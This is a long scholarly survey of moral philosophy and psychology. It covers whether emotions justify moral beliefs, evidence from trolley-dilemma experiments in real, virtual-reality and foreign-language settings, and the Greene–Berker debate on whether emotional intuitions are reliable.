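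*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes a later experiment with people, in which 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive painful shocks or shock a third person instead. This time, answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did, though Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". To spare the pair, participants had to walk up to the third person and press a button on that person's shoulder. Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share out the pain. Some thought two people in pain at least had each other. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate.

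Someone reading about a trolley would think of few of these reasons, but the reasons need not come from stronger feeling. Participants knew who had already suffered, which a written case could also state. They also knew that the people in the chairs had volunteered, and in 2018 Bostyn and colleagues had rejected human victims partly because consent would distort the dilemma. The effect of physical closeness is also unclear. It made no significant difference to participants' choices here, but Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, reports a finding that people are less willing to sacrifice someone who feels close by.

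Real cases can also involve little emotion. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, put other participants' one-dollar bonuses on the trolley tracks instead of people. The 301 decision-makers had answered ordinary trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier, and those answers partly predicted their new choices. When there were bonuses on both tracks, more than four in five participants always chose to destroy the smaller number. Scores on a test of whether people stop to check a tempting wrong answer predicted choices more reliably than personality did. The loss of a dollar is unlikely to horrify anyone, so the link between stated and actual choices does not seem to require strong emotion. But because the stakes were low, the result may not carry over to serious harm.

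### Shocks for money

People may also behave worse in reality than they expect. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 participants £20 each and told them that another person would receive a series of 20 shocks. The participants had met this person and felt a mild shock themselves. They could spend up to £1 each time to weaken or cancel the shock, while watching what they took to be live video of his hand. At the end, they could multiply whatever they had kept by up to ten. They kept an average of £12.52. Another 26 people read a short description and said what they would do, and their choices would have left them with an average of £1.53. Of 88 people asked to predict the difference, 74% expected participants to be kinder when the shocks were real.

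The obvious explanation is that only real money tempts people. If so, the participants may have agreed with the readers that they ought to pay, but failed to do it. The readers also had to choose between paying to stop the shocks and keeping the money, whereas the participants made 20 small decisions and could compromise on each. Concern for reputation might have made the readers look generous too, though among the participants, feeling watched was not significantly related to how much they kept.

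FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imaginary version more detailed in stages. In the most detailed one, 15 people met the other person, felt the sample shock and worked through all 20 decisions, but knew that the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people who had real money. With so few participants, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference, but it suggests much of the original gap came from missing detail or the form of the question. The result also weakens the temptation explanation, since these people had no money to gain. FeldmanHall and colleagues think vivid details let real-life motives take effect. That may be right, but working through 20 small decisions could have produced the same result without changing what anyone felt.

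*The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* is more directly about judgment, because it measured what people thought someone should do. It found that, in a real game show, more people thought a player should press a button at another player's expense than thought an audience member should.

When people only imagined the game show, the difference was reversed. The researchers suggest that the real situation put people in a "hot" emotional state, but a real show also makes the rules and the people vivid.

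### Virtual footbridges

Experimenters can't let people push a man to his death, but virtual reality can simulate the choice more closely than a written story. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) used headsets to place 20 people on a virtual footbridge behind a large man. A voice told them they could save the people on the track by pushing him, and they had ten seconds to do so with a joystick. Another 20 people read the case. On the virtual bridge, 70% pushed, whereas 20% of the readers called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it. In a second experiment with 60 people, the figures were 63% on the bridge and 10% for each written question.

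Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, review later versions of the experiment. The increase appears in all of these footbridge comparisons, but its size varies widely:

| Experiment | Accepted pushing in writing | Pushed in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|
| Francis and colleagues, first experiment | 20% | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, second experiment | 10% | 63% |
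| Robotic device that simulates the physical push | 41% | 54% |
| Alcohol experiment, placebo group | 25% | 75% |
| Comparison of people's reasons | 31% | 43% |
| Comparison of a push with a gesture, push only | 18% | 53% |

Virtual reality seems to arouse people. In the first experiment, heart rate rose by about five beats a minute on the bridge and hardly changed among the readers. But people whose hearts sped up more were no more or less likely to push. Francis and colleagues measured heart rate before the task and after participants had seen somebody die, so the measurements may be a poor guide to arousal at the moment of decision. Studies of the virtual switch case conflict. Pucci and Gagliardi report that greater arousal went with fewer sacrifices in an experiment by Carlos Navarrete and colleagues, and with more sacrifices in one by Indrajeet Patil and colleagues.

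A sentimentalist can explain this conflict, because measuring arousal does not show what a person is reacting to. One participant's heart may race at the thought of pushing the man, and another's at the sight of five people about to die. This is reasonable, but it means that researchers cannot test the theory with a heart monitor unless they also find out what each person's feeling is directed at.

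The extra pushing has other possible explanations. The voice suggests the push and tells participants to do it now if they are going to. Participants know that the man is only a computer graphic. The five people shout for help as the trolley approaches, while the large man shouts only if someone pushes him. Francis and colleagues ruled out the joystick as the cause, since people who used one to answer written dilemmas gave much the same answers as people who used a keyboard. The idea that visible victims make the difference has had less support, because participants did not push significantly more often when researchers made the deaths of the five easier to see and hear.

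One experiment in the review compared people who work in helping professions with people who do not. The professionals showed less arousal and less regret in the virtual footbridge case, but the two groups did not differ significantly in what they did or in how they judged the written case. The experiment therefore gives no sign that calmer people choose differently, though with 60 participants it could have missed a modest difference. It is still better evidence about detachment than a comparison of virtual and written cases, because it varied the judge and kept the case the same.

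### Dilemmas in a foreign language

Presenting a story in a foreign language might also detach people from it without making it any more or less real. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave the footbridge case to 317 people, about half of them in a foreign language. Of those who read it in their native language, 20% chose to push, compared with 33% of those who read it in a foreign one. In a second experiment with 725 people, the figures were 18% and 44%. In the switch case, about 80% chose to divert the trolley in either language.

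Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language weakens people's emotional response to the push. They did not measure emotion, but they had evidence against two other explanations. If people who struggled with the language had answered at random, fewer of them should have chosen to divert the trolley, but this did not happen. And if Spanish, for example, made people think of the norms of Spanish-speaking societies, it should have affected native speakers too. Instead, native speakers of Spanish and English each chose to push more often when using the other language.

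Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, did ask 152 Chinese students how upset, worried and sad the footbridge and switch cases made them. The students who read in English were less distressed, at 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.4, and more willing to approve of the push. But English reduced distress equally in the switch case, where it did not change the verdicts, and differences in distress did not account for its effect on the footbridge verdicts. The students also found the switch case slightly more distressing than the footbridge. Geipel and colleagues propose that a foreign language makes norms harder to bring to mind, since people learn most norms in their native language.

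This is a serious problem for the claim that general distress explains the effect. It is a smaller problem for sentimentalists, because a student may be sad about the five deaths whichever case she reads. Nobody asked the students whether they felt indignant at the push or would feel guilty about it. Prinz could accept the explanation from norms, since he thinks a norm is a stored sentiment. A foreign language may also slow people down or lead them to think about the case more abstractly.

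The foreign-language effect may be too small to settle the matter. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a meta-analysis that found it only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, and even there it fell below the usual threshold for a small effect. A small average could hide opposing influences, for instance if a foreign language weakened people's concern for both norms and consequences. Even so, the early difference of 26 percentage points is a poor guide to the usual effect of a foreign language.

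### How a judgment thins

These experiments treat the detached verdict and the engaged verdict as two answers to one question. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in *Emotion and Moral Judgment* (2003), thinks the detached verdict develops from the engaged one. On her view, a person who pities someone sees him as pitiful, and thought and feeling are inseparable in this way of seeing him. The most basic moral judgments express such states, as when Leah watches the shopkeeper cheat the blind man and says "That's contemptible".

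The judgment then goes through what Zagzebski calls thinning. That evening, Leah may tell a friend that the shopkeeper behaved contemptibly, but with less contempt than she felt in the shop. A year later, she may say only that it is wrong to short-change people. Zagzebski thinks that people need thinned judgments to reason together and to communicate with those who do not share the emotion. But the judgment no longer comes with the emotion that would move Leah to act. Zagzebski uses this to explain moral weakness and apathy, in which people judge that they ought to do something but do not do it.

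Her account fits the readers who said they would give up nearly all of their £20. Their judgment that they should pay may have been thin, and they had not yet been tempted by actual money in front of them. Her account also resembles Kauppinen's distinction between an intuition and the intuitive attraction that remains once the feeling has faded. But a thinner judgment need not be a worse one. When Leah learns that the note was a ten, her thin belief that the shopkeeper did nothing wrong is true, and the contempt she still feels is mistaken. Also, not every detached judgment comes from an earlier emotion. Someone may accept Sidgwick's principle of impartiality without ever having felt anything about it.

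### Feelings about cases that do not exist

Imagined cases raise a further difficulty for philosophers who compare emotions with perceptions. If Leah's anger is like seeing, the injustice in front of her helps to cause it. But Anna only imagines the man on the footbridge, so there is no actual injustice for her indignation to respond to. People still seem to learn about right and wrong by thinking about invented cases. Michael Milona calls this difficulty the armchair challenge in *Armchair Evaluative Knowledge and Sentimental Perceptualism*. Intellectualists such as Huemer do not face it in this form, because they think understanding a moral claim can be enough to see that it is true.

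Milona finds some quick replies unsatisfying. Anna might use the imagined case to predict how she would feel about a real push, but for a perceptualist this would be a very indirect way to find out whether pushing is wrong. Or her reflection might put her in touch with wrongness itself rather than with any wrong act, but then feelings about imagined cases would work quite differently from feelings about real ones, which respond to particular acts. A perceptualist could also hold that feelings about real cases always carry more authority, but Milona would accept this only if nothing better were available.

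His own answer starts with how an emotion comes to be about a value. Indignation may be about injustice because real injustices tend to cause it and because its function is to respond to them. Once indignation has this content, it can keep that content when a person only imagines a case. Similarly, someone can picture a green apple in a room with nothing green in it, because her capacity to represent green comes from her dealings with green things. Anna's indignation then presents the imagined push as unjust without presenting any injustice as actually taking place.

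This explains how feelings about imagined cases can have the right subject matter. The explanation requires that injustice can cause feelings, which many moral realists deny. It also leaves open how accurate such feelings are, especially about cases very unlike the ones that gave indignation its function. Milona suggests one reason real experience might sometimes deserve priority. Contact with real injustice can change how a person is disposed to feel, whereas in imagination she may have only her existing dispositions to rely on.

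### Is engaged judgment better?

Engagement helps most when a person has not grasped what an act does to people, as Fred had not grasped what slavery does. The participants who watched two people receive shocks began to care about who had already suffered, which is relevant on most moral views. In the virtual reality experiment where participants gave their reasons, those on the bridge talked more about the people in danger, while those who read the case talked more about what the choice would mean for themselves.

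But people can be engaged with the wrong thing. The participants who kept £12.52 had real money in front of them, and nobody would conclude from their choices that the readers were wrong to think they should pay. Comparing verdicts also does not settle which judge is better placed. If people approve of the push in Spanish and reject it in English, something irrelevant has influenced at least one of the answers. A utilitarian will say that the native language causes a misleading aversion, and her opponent will say that the foreign language makes it harder to grasp what it means to push a man to his death. Both use their view of the push to decide which reader sees it clearly.

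So engagement alone does not make a judgment better. An engaged judgment is likely to be better when the judge's feelings respond to everyone the act affects, as Hume's common point of view requires, and when she would otherwise overlook what happens to them. A person on the virtual footbridge is more engaged than someone reading about the case, but she hears five people shouting for help and nothing from the man in front of her.

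## Can a feeling justify a moral belief?

Epistemic sentimentalists think that feelings can justify moral beliefs as well as help people notice how an act affects others. Cowan, in *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness*, defines their view as the claim that emotions are a source of immediate, defeasible justification for evaluative beliefs, and that people sometimes base justified evaluative beliefs on them. Justification for a belief is immediate if it does not depend on justification for another, supporting belief. On this view, a woman who feels guilty about lying to her partner has a reason to believe that the lie was wrong, even if she has no justification for believing that lying is wrong in general. The justification is defeasible because new information can remove it.

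The view that emotions can justify moral beliefs is attractive because emotions could end the regress that Hutcheson pointed out, in which each moral justification needs another. It also relies on emotions, which people undoubtedly have, instead of a faculty of rational intuition, which many philosophers doubt exists.

Most defenders of the view rely on a principle from the theory of perception. *The prospects of emotional dogmatism* (Harrison, 2020) states the principle this way: if something perceptually seems to be so, the perceiver thereby has immediate justification for believing it, unless she has a defeater. Someone who sees a blue mug may believe that there is a blue mug in front of her without first proving that her eyes work. The emotional version applies the same principle to how things seem to a person in anger, guilt or awe. This requires that emotions are appearances, as Kauppinen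 and the perceptual theorists think. Intellectualists such as Huemer can apply the principle to intellectual seemings instead.

Other sentimentalists say that an emotion justifies a belief if it comes from a reliable process. This leaves open whether emotions are accurate often enough to qualify. Harrison (2021) argues in *Affective Justification* that reliability would not be enough, because a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right, but who has no reason to trust them, does not seem justified in believing them.

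### What anger adds to the facts

In one of Cowan's examples, James tells colleagues at a Christmas party intimate details about his partner, knowing she would be horrified, and afterwards feels guilty. Suppose his partner, Nina, finds out and is angry. Several beliefs are involved, and her anger could support only the last.

| What Nina believes | What supports it apart from her anger | What her anger could add |
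|---|---|---|
| James told his colleagues about her private life. | She overheard him, or a colleague told her. | Nothing |
| He knew she wanted it kept secret. | She remembers asking him not to repeat it. | Nothing |
| He wronged her. | The facts above, together with a moral belief about breaking confidences. | A reason to believe it even without that moral belief, if epistemic sentimentalism is true |

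If Nina has no good reason to believe the gossip, her anger cannot make up for that. Even with good evidence of what James did, she still has to get from the facts to the moral belief. If she already thinks it wrong to break a confidence to amuse people at a party, she can infer that James wronged her. A calm friend who knows the same facts and shares that belief seems just as entitled to the conclusion, so in this case Nina's anger adds little or nothing to her justification.

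Nina's anger could add more if her principles did not settle the matter. Suppose James told only one colleague, a nurse, because he was worried about Nina's health, but he also enjoyed telling the story. Nina thinks confidentiality has exceptions, but she has no rule that covers this case. A sentimentalist will say that her anger gives her a reason to believe James wronged her, one that neither the facts nor her principles supply.

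### "Why are you angry?"

Michael Brady, whose *Emotional Insight* (2013) contains the best-known criticism of epistemic sentimentalism, denies that Nina gains any such reason. He points out that we can ask someone for her reasons for fearing a dog, but not for seeing one. And if a friend asked Nina why she thinks James wronged her, "because I'm angry" would be a poor answer, and she should say what he did. Brady concludes that an emotion stands in for the reasons behind it.

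One part of this argument is that we can have reasons for emotions but not for perceptions. Cowan replies that we can have reasons for some appearances too. He imagines a detective to whom a suspect seems guilty after he makes a careless mistake about her alibi. We can sensibly ask him why she seems guilty. Milona, in *What Perceptualists Can Say About Reasons for Emotion*, similarly argues that even sensory experiences can be rationally assessed, though not in a fundamental way. *Honing the Haptics of the Heart* adds a developmental explanation, that emotions become open to criticism because children learn to interpret situations and regulate their emotions together with the people around them. These replies make emotion and perception look more alike. But the detective's impression does not justify believing that the suspect is guilty, because it is based on his mistake. If emotions are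 like that impression, whether they justify a moral belief also depends on what they are based on.

The other part of Brady's argument concerns what people say when someone challenges their moral beliefs. Cowan distinguishes having a justification from being able to show that one has it. Most people are justified in believing that two and two make four, but few could defend that belief without arguing in a circle. He adds that if Nina answered "because I'm angry", she would only be asked why she is angry, so it is natural for her to cite the facts straight away. This explains her answer while allowing that her anger helps justify her belief. But citing the facts would be just as natural if her anger did nothing to justify it, so the way people defend moral beliefs is poor evidence for either side.

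Vahid (2025) argues in *The perceptual model* that the stand-in objection confuses the reasons that exist with the reasons a person possesses. What James did is a reason to think he wronged Nina, whether or not she knows about it. Her anger may be the same event as her possessing that reason, described less fully. This would explain why she cites the disclosure and not her feelings. But the calm friend seems to possess the same reason, so anger may be only one way of possessing a reason, and Nina need not have more evidence than her friend.

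### Evidence for its own fittingness

Brady's other objection starts from neo-sentimentalism, which holds that judging James's conduct offensive is judging that it merits anger. On this view, evidence that the conduct is offensive is also evidence that anger at it is fitting. So if Nina's anger were evidence that the conduct is offensive, it would also be evidence that the anger itself is fitting, which seems absurd. Cowan (2015) defends epistemic sentimentalism against objections of this kind.

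In his later paper, he answers the related objection that emotions would justify themselves. An emotion might justify beliefs without justifying itself, just as a Catholic priest can hear other people's confessions but not his own. If Nina's anger leads her to believe that James wronged her, that belief does not further justify her anger. The analogy shows that such a limit is possible, but does not explain why emotions should have it.

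Sight is a more helpful comparison. If a wall looks red to someone, she has a reason to believe that it is red. She cannot test her eyesight by then concluding that the wall looks the way it is, but she can still learn its colour by looking. Cowan notes that this kind of worry affects any theory on which experiences justify beliefs. So Brady is right that Nina cannot use her anger to check her anger, and must check it some other way, perhaps by asking whether she would be as angry with a friend who had done the same. But it does not follow that her anger gave her no reason for her belief in the first place.

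Brogaard and Chudnoff's *Against Emotional Dogmatism* (2016) makes a similar point about experience. According to Harrison, they think anger could make Nina aware of an offence only if it presented itself as merited, and they deny that emotions do this. Harrison replies that other philosophers believe emotions do. Angry people often feel they are right to be angry, but it is hard to tell by introspection whether this is part of their anger or a judgment about it.

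### What an emotion inherits

The cognitive-base objection is more serious. Nina's anger depends on a belief about what James did, and gives her no support if that belief is unjustified. So it seems that an emotion can only pass on support it gets from its cognitive base.

Cowan accepts that emotions depend on their cognitive bases in this way and therefore do not provide immediate justification in the strict sense. But he argues that they can generate new justification. Nina needs justification for her factual beliefs, but she may not need any for a moral belief such as "breaking confidences is wrong". Her anger could then justify a moral conclusion based on those facts, which would end the regress of moral beliefs. Cowan compares this with the view that minds depend on brains but are something over and above them.

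This is the best reply to the objection, because depending on facts is harmless, unlike depending on prior moral beliefs. But it shows only that anger could add something. Cowan acknowledges that a moral judgment might arise just as well directly from the facts and a person's background commitments, unless emotions present acts in some special way.

Milona and Naar, in *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*, also think that dependence on a cognitive base is not a problem in itself, since a hiker can fear a bear without first thinking about her reasons to avoid it. They take an objection from the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood more seriously. When a mother gets angry at seeing other children bully her son, what she sees and her disposition to get angry at such things seem to explain her anger completely, so the injustice itself does not cause her anger the way a red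 wall causes an experience of red.

Milona and Naar answer that the same reasoning would imply that sight doesn't respond to the world either. The light reaching our eyes and the workings of our visual system explain why a jar looks round to us, but the light has its pattern because the jar is round. Similarly, the mother would have been just as angry if the children had mocked her son's height instead of shoving him into the mud. Her anger therefore depends on something these acts have in common, perhaps that both give her reason to intervene. The reply works only if moral features can be causes, but it does show that intermediate steps do not rule this out.

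The philosopher Kendall Walton holds that we can literally see things through photographs, because a camera records them mechanically, but not through drawings, which depend on what the artist believes. Milona and Naar argue that anger based on perception or memory can be like seeing through a photograph, whereas anger based on testimony is more like looking at a drawing. If Nina overheard James, her anger could justify the belief that he wronged her without inference. If a colleague told her what he said, she would have to infer that he wronged her from her anger and her factual belief together, perhaps relying on a view about how trustworthy her anger is.

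This keeps the analogy with perception close. But Nina may be equally sure of the facts and equally angry in both cases, and it is odd that her anger should support her moral belief so differently. Cowan's view treats the two cases alike, which seems more natural. Milona and Naar object that no other mental state clearly works as he describes, giving immediate justification only if another attitude is justified.

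Deonna and Teroni ask what Nina must be aware of for her anger to be justified. If she must first judge that James's conduct was offensive, her anger can't support that judgment, because it comes afterwards. If she must first have an unemotional impression that it was offensive, that impression justifies the judgment, rather than her anger. A simpler view is that she need only be aware of the facts that make his conduct offensive. Her anger would count as a response to an offence if, for example, she would also have been angry at him for reading her private emails, but not for giving her secret away by accident.

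The simpler view leaves room for anger to support her belief. Deonna and Teroni associate this combination with Mitchell, whose *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* (2017) argues that emotions can be reasons for evaluative beliefs. Treading on someone's foot, reading her emails and keeping her waiting for an hour have little in common as bare facts. Perhaps the anger they arouse allows people to class them all as offences, in which case knowing the facts alone would not justify the belief.

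But Deonna and Teroni doubt that the combination is stable. If awareness of the facts can justify Nina's anger, it is unclear why that awareness cannot justify her moral belief directly. Treating her anger as further evidence may count the same evidence twice, since the anger would only pass on that evidence without adding to it. They allow that people might still need emotions to understand what words such as "offensive" mean.

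The double-counting objection is convincing when James entertains a party with Nina's secrets, but less so when he tells the nurse. In that case, Nina could know every relevant fact and still not see whether they amount to a wrong. Intellectualists will say that her understanding enables her to recognise the wrong, and sentimentalists will say that her anger does. The objection depends on the assumption that she can recognise it without anger, so it does not settle which of them is right.

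### The hopeful prospector

The philosopher Peter Markie used an example to challenge the principle that appearances justify beliefs. Two prospectors look at a nugget. It looks like gold to the expert because he has learned to recognise gold, and to the novice because he badly wants to find some. According to the principle, both have a reason to believe that it is gold. Emotions seem especially open to this objection because they depend so much on what people want. Brady describes an interviewer whose unease about a candidate makes the candidate seem untrustworthy.

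Defenders of the principle can accept that the novice has some justification and add that he loses it when he realises that hope is affecting what he sees. Harrison replies with the example of a person who longs to be liked. She has come to think that anyone who remembers her name is very fond of her, so she is overjoyed whenever someone does. While she knows that her joy comes from this longing, it does not justify her in believing that something good has happened to her. The principle implies that the joy would justify this belief if she forgot its source, but forgetting a reason to distrust a feeling should not make the feeling better evidence.

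Elijah Chudnoff proposes a stricter principle for perception, which requires that the experience also make a person seem aware of what makes her belief true. This excludes the novice, who cannot see the nugget's chemical composition. Harrison argues that the requirement does not work for emotions. If what makes the interviewer's belief true is the candidate's untrustworthiness, he meets the requirement even if his unease comes from prejudice against women, because he seems to be aware of that untrustworthiness. If what makes the belief true is the candidate's behaviour, such as a smirk or an evasive glance, the requirement excludes the prejudice but also many respectable emotions. People in awe of a painting, for example, often can't say which of its features make it beautiful.

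Matthew McGrath suggests instead that the novice makes something like a bad inference, from "this is a yellowish pebble" to "this is gold". Cowan adapts the idea to emotions, so that an emotion supports a moral belief only if it is a good response to the facts in light of the person's commitments. Nina's commitments might include the thought that trust matters in a relationship. Cowan says such commitments do not directly support the conclusion that breaking a confidence was wrong. That is doubtful, since the importance of trust is a large part of why breaking a confidence is wrong. McGrath also thinks appearances formed in this way can only pass on justification, whereas Cowan needs them to create it.

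The desire objection does not count equally against all emotions. Deonna and Teroni point out that someone has to care about justice to be indignant when a father beats a toddler, but that her indignation would be appropriate whether she cared or not. Her concern makes her sensitive to a real injustice. In the same way, Nina's concern for her privacy may help her recognise a betrayal. If she is angry because she wants an excuse to leave James, she is more like the novice prospector. Both kinds of anger may feel the same, and she may not be able to tell which she has. So the objection is strong against the claim that how an emotion presents things is enough to justify a belief, but weaker against the claim that emotions with the right history can justify one.

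Harrison defends a view of the second kind. She thinks emotions justify evaluative beliefs when they come from learned competences. Nina's anger would resemble the expert's ability to recognize gold if experience had taught her to tell betrayals from harmless indiscretions. This view handles the case of the prospectors well, but it gives up the idea that an appearance is enough by itself to justify a belief.

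### Seeing an act as wrong

Hutton (2024), in *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, proposes that an emotion can change a person's perceptual experience so that she perceives an act as wrong. He takes seriously descriptions like George Orwell's, who wrote in an essay about a hanging that he saw "the unspeakable wrongness of cutting a life short" when the condemned man stepped aside to avoid a puddle. Similarly, if Nina overheard James, her anger might make his telling of the story sound like a betrayal to her. Kauppinen would count her anger itself as the moral appearance, whereas Hutton proposes that the anger produces a further, perceptual appearance.

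Hutton accepts that such perceptions justify moral beliefs only if the emotions behind them are justified. But he thinks a justified emotion requires only some non-moral information and a fitting response to it. Since neither requires a justified moral belief, these perceptions could end the regress, much as Cowan thinks emotions can.

On Hutton's proposal, emotion influences perception in the same way that hope makes a pebble look like gold to a prospector. Hutton can exclude cases like a bigot's anger at a harmless stranger, because that anger is not fitting. But the stranger may look as menacing to the bigot as James's conduct sounds treacherous to Nina. Their beliefs differ in justification because only Nina's anger is fitting, and the vividness of her perception does not show that it is.

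It is also unclear what the extra perception contributes. If Nina's anger is justified and already presents James's conduct as wrong, she doesn't need the perception to support her belief. Hutton used a similar point in *Moral Experience* to argue that an emotion need not produce a separate intuition. The proposal is also hard to extend to people who only read about a wrong, as readers of the footbridge case do, because they see no act that their anger could make look wrong.

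### If emotions only prompt inquiry

Brady thinks emotions matter because they direct attention and make people look for reasons. Deonna and Teroni compare emotions, on this view, to alarm bells. Someone who wakes in fear at a noise goes to find out what caused it. Someone who feels vaguely ashamed the morning after a party goes over what she said until she realizes that she made a fool of herself. If the search succeeds, she understands why her first reaction was right, which she could not have learned from the feeling alone.

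That would still be an important role. Nina's anger might lead her to ask whom James told and why, questions she might never have asked without it. But it would no longer be a starting point for justification. Once she has learned about the nurse, James's worry and his enjoyment of the story, she needs some other way of deciding whether he wronged her. Brady's view therefore needs an account of how people recognise moral reasons, and an intellectualist could supply one.

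The comparison with an alarm also gives sentimentalists some support. If a fire alarm is usually right, its ringing is some evidence of a fire until somebody has checked. Nina's anger might similarly be some evidence that James wronged her. But she would be inferring this from how often her anger has been right before, so her anger would support the belief less directly than epistemic sentimentalists claim.

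The two views differ on what to conclude when the search for a principle fails. Suppose a philosopher is indignant at the man who pushes in the footbridge case, but after years of thought she has not found a principle that explains why he acts wrongly. If indignation only prompts inquiry, she should give it no further weight against the utilitarian's argument. If it justifies belief, as epistemic sentimentalists think, she still has some reason to believe that the push is wrong, and the utilitarian has to give her a reason to distrust her indignation.

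## Does emotional origin make intuitions unreliable?

Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, and Joshua Greene believe science gives us reason to distrust indignation at the man who pushes. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer discusses critics who use intuitions to argue against utilitarianism, for example by pointing out that it might require a sheriff to frame an innocent man to stop a mob from lynching half a dozen others. He doubts that such intuitions have any authority if they are only "the biological residue of our evolutionary history".

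Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, quotes Singer's account of where the intuitions come from. For most of our history, people lived in small groups and could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. They evolved quick emotional reactions to such violence, but not to throwing switches. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether someone kills by a method a million years old or two hundred years old.

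Greene adds that people readily invent reasons for choices they would have made anyway. He describes an experiment in which people chose between identical pairs of tights, tended to prefer the ones on the right, and then praised the knit or the sheerness. He suspects that philosophers who construct principles against pushing the man are similarly defending a verdict they had already reached emotionally.

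An evolutionary origin is not enough to discredit an intuition. Singer himself traces indignation at cheats to animals like monkeys, which may attack a partner that accepts grooming and does not return it. If that history undermined the feeling, Leah's anger at the shopkeeper would be as suspect as indignation at the push. Berker adds that our capacity for mathematics presumably has an evolutionary basis too, and so do the intuitions that favour utilitarianism.

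### The push and the trapdoor

Berker thinks Singer and Greene have a better argument, which does not depend on evolution:

1. The emotional process that makes people reject the push responds to whether a harm is "personal", roughly meaning up close.
2. Whether a harm is personal in this sense is morally irrelevant.
3. So the process responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. So we should discount the intuitions it produces, but not the intuition that it is better to save more people.

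The second premise is a moral judgment, which brain scans cannot establish. Berker argues that once we accept it, the brain data add nothing to the argument. The argument would be just as good without the word "emotional". He allows that scans might suggest where to look for an error, much as a friend's tip about a theorem might help a mathematician find a proof without being part of it.

Berker also doubts the first premise. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. Someone can save them by pushing the tray around, but it will hit and kill a bystander. Pushing the tray is a personal harm by the criteria Greene first used, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible.

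In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a reply circulated as work in progress, Greene (2010) agrees that his argument needs a moral premise but denies that the science therefore contributes nothing. If researchers found that a defendant's race influences juries in capital cases, we could conclude that some of the juries' decisions are unfair only if we also thought race ought to be irrelevant. It would still be absurd to say that the research contributed nothing to that conclusion.

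Greene's evidence about the push comes from a 2009 study in which he and his colleagues gave separate groups of people different versions of the footbridge case:

| What the agent does | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Pushes the man with his hands | 31% |
| Pushes the man with a pole | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor under the man, using a switch beside him | 59% |
| Opens the trapdoor using a switch elsewhere | 63% |

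Pushing the man affected people's judgments, but touching him or standing near him made little difference. The effect of pushing remained when the researchers accounted for people's doubts about whether the plan would work. Greene points out that hardly anyone, utilitarian or not, thinks muscular force matters morally in itself.

Greene is right that this finding matters to the argument, because no philosopher could have discovered by reflection that a pole would change people's verdicts so little and a trapdoor so much. But Berker is right that emotion isn't what makes the verdicts suspect, since they would be just as suspect if people had reached them by calm, unconscious inference. The study is evidence that people respond to the wrong feature, but not that emotion causes them to.

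The finding also discredits only part of the intuition, because more than a third of participants objected even in the distant trapdoor case, where nobody pushes anyone. Similarly, a jury's racial bias is a reason to re-examine its convictions, but it does not show that every defendant was innocent.

Greene thinks utilitarian judgments avoid this criticism, because someone who only counts lives gives the same answer whether the man is pushed or dropped. Berker objects that a way of thinking can also go wrong by ignoring something relevant. A critic of utilitarianism will say that counting lives ignores that the man on the bridge is a separate person who gains nothing from the rescue. Greene's data cannot show that this fact is irrelevant.

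People's judgments about numbers of lives can also depend on irrelevant features. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. Participants preferred, by three to one, a programme that would certainly save 200 of them to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the researchers described the first programme as one under which 400 people would die, the preference almost exactly reversed. Greene could reply that a careful utilitarian would notice the two descriptions are equivalent, but a careful opponent of pushing can also notice that force is irrelevant and ask whether using the trapdoor still seems wrong.

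### New problems and old reactions

Greene has another argument, which does not require us to agree beforehand about which features matter. He compares intuitions to a camera's automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and deliberate reasoning to its manual mode. Intuitions work well for familiar problems because trial and error has shaped them, over a person's life, the history of her culture or the evolution of her species. Greene thinks it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they also worked well for fundamentally new problems, such as global warming.

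One of Greene's examples is a half-brother and half-sister in Britain who met as adults and fell in love. He asks us to suppose that both have been sterilised. If people find incest repulsive because inbreeding causes genetic disease, he sees no reason to give their revulsion any weight in this case. He accepts that there might be another justification for condemning the couple, but says those who condemn them would have to provide it.

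This argument depends on what counts as a new problem, and *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity. The footbridge case shows why the notion is difficult to apply. Few people have ever had to stop a trolley with a man's body, but people have always had to decide whether they may kill one person for the benefit of others. The problem is new under the first description and very old under the second. To choose between them, we have to decide which features of the case matter, a decision Greene hoped to avoid.

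The argument also applies to the absence of feeling. Greene and Singer both think people do too little about distant poverty because statistics about children overseas don't arouse the emotion that a child drowning in front of them would. If so, someone who feels nothing about a case should not take that as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Feelings as learned skills

James Woodward and John Allman defend moral feelings as reactions that experience can train. A nurse's unease about patients can be trained in a similar way. She soon finds out whether each patient got worse, and after hundreds of patients, her unease may be worth acting on even if she can't explain it. Berker notes that Woodward and Allman cite research in which quick emotional processes seemed to produce better non-moral decisions than deliberation did.

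The philosopher Peter Railton developed this idea in 2014. *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) summarises Railton's main example, a fictional defence lawyer who has strong evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detachment, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling drew on years of experience she could not have put into words. Railton argues that humans share with other mammals a flexible system for learning through feelings, and that it can make moral intuitions more sophisticated than they seem. He thinks people who condemn the siblings in Haidt's story may be sensing a real risk.

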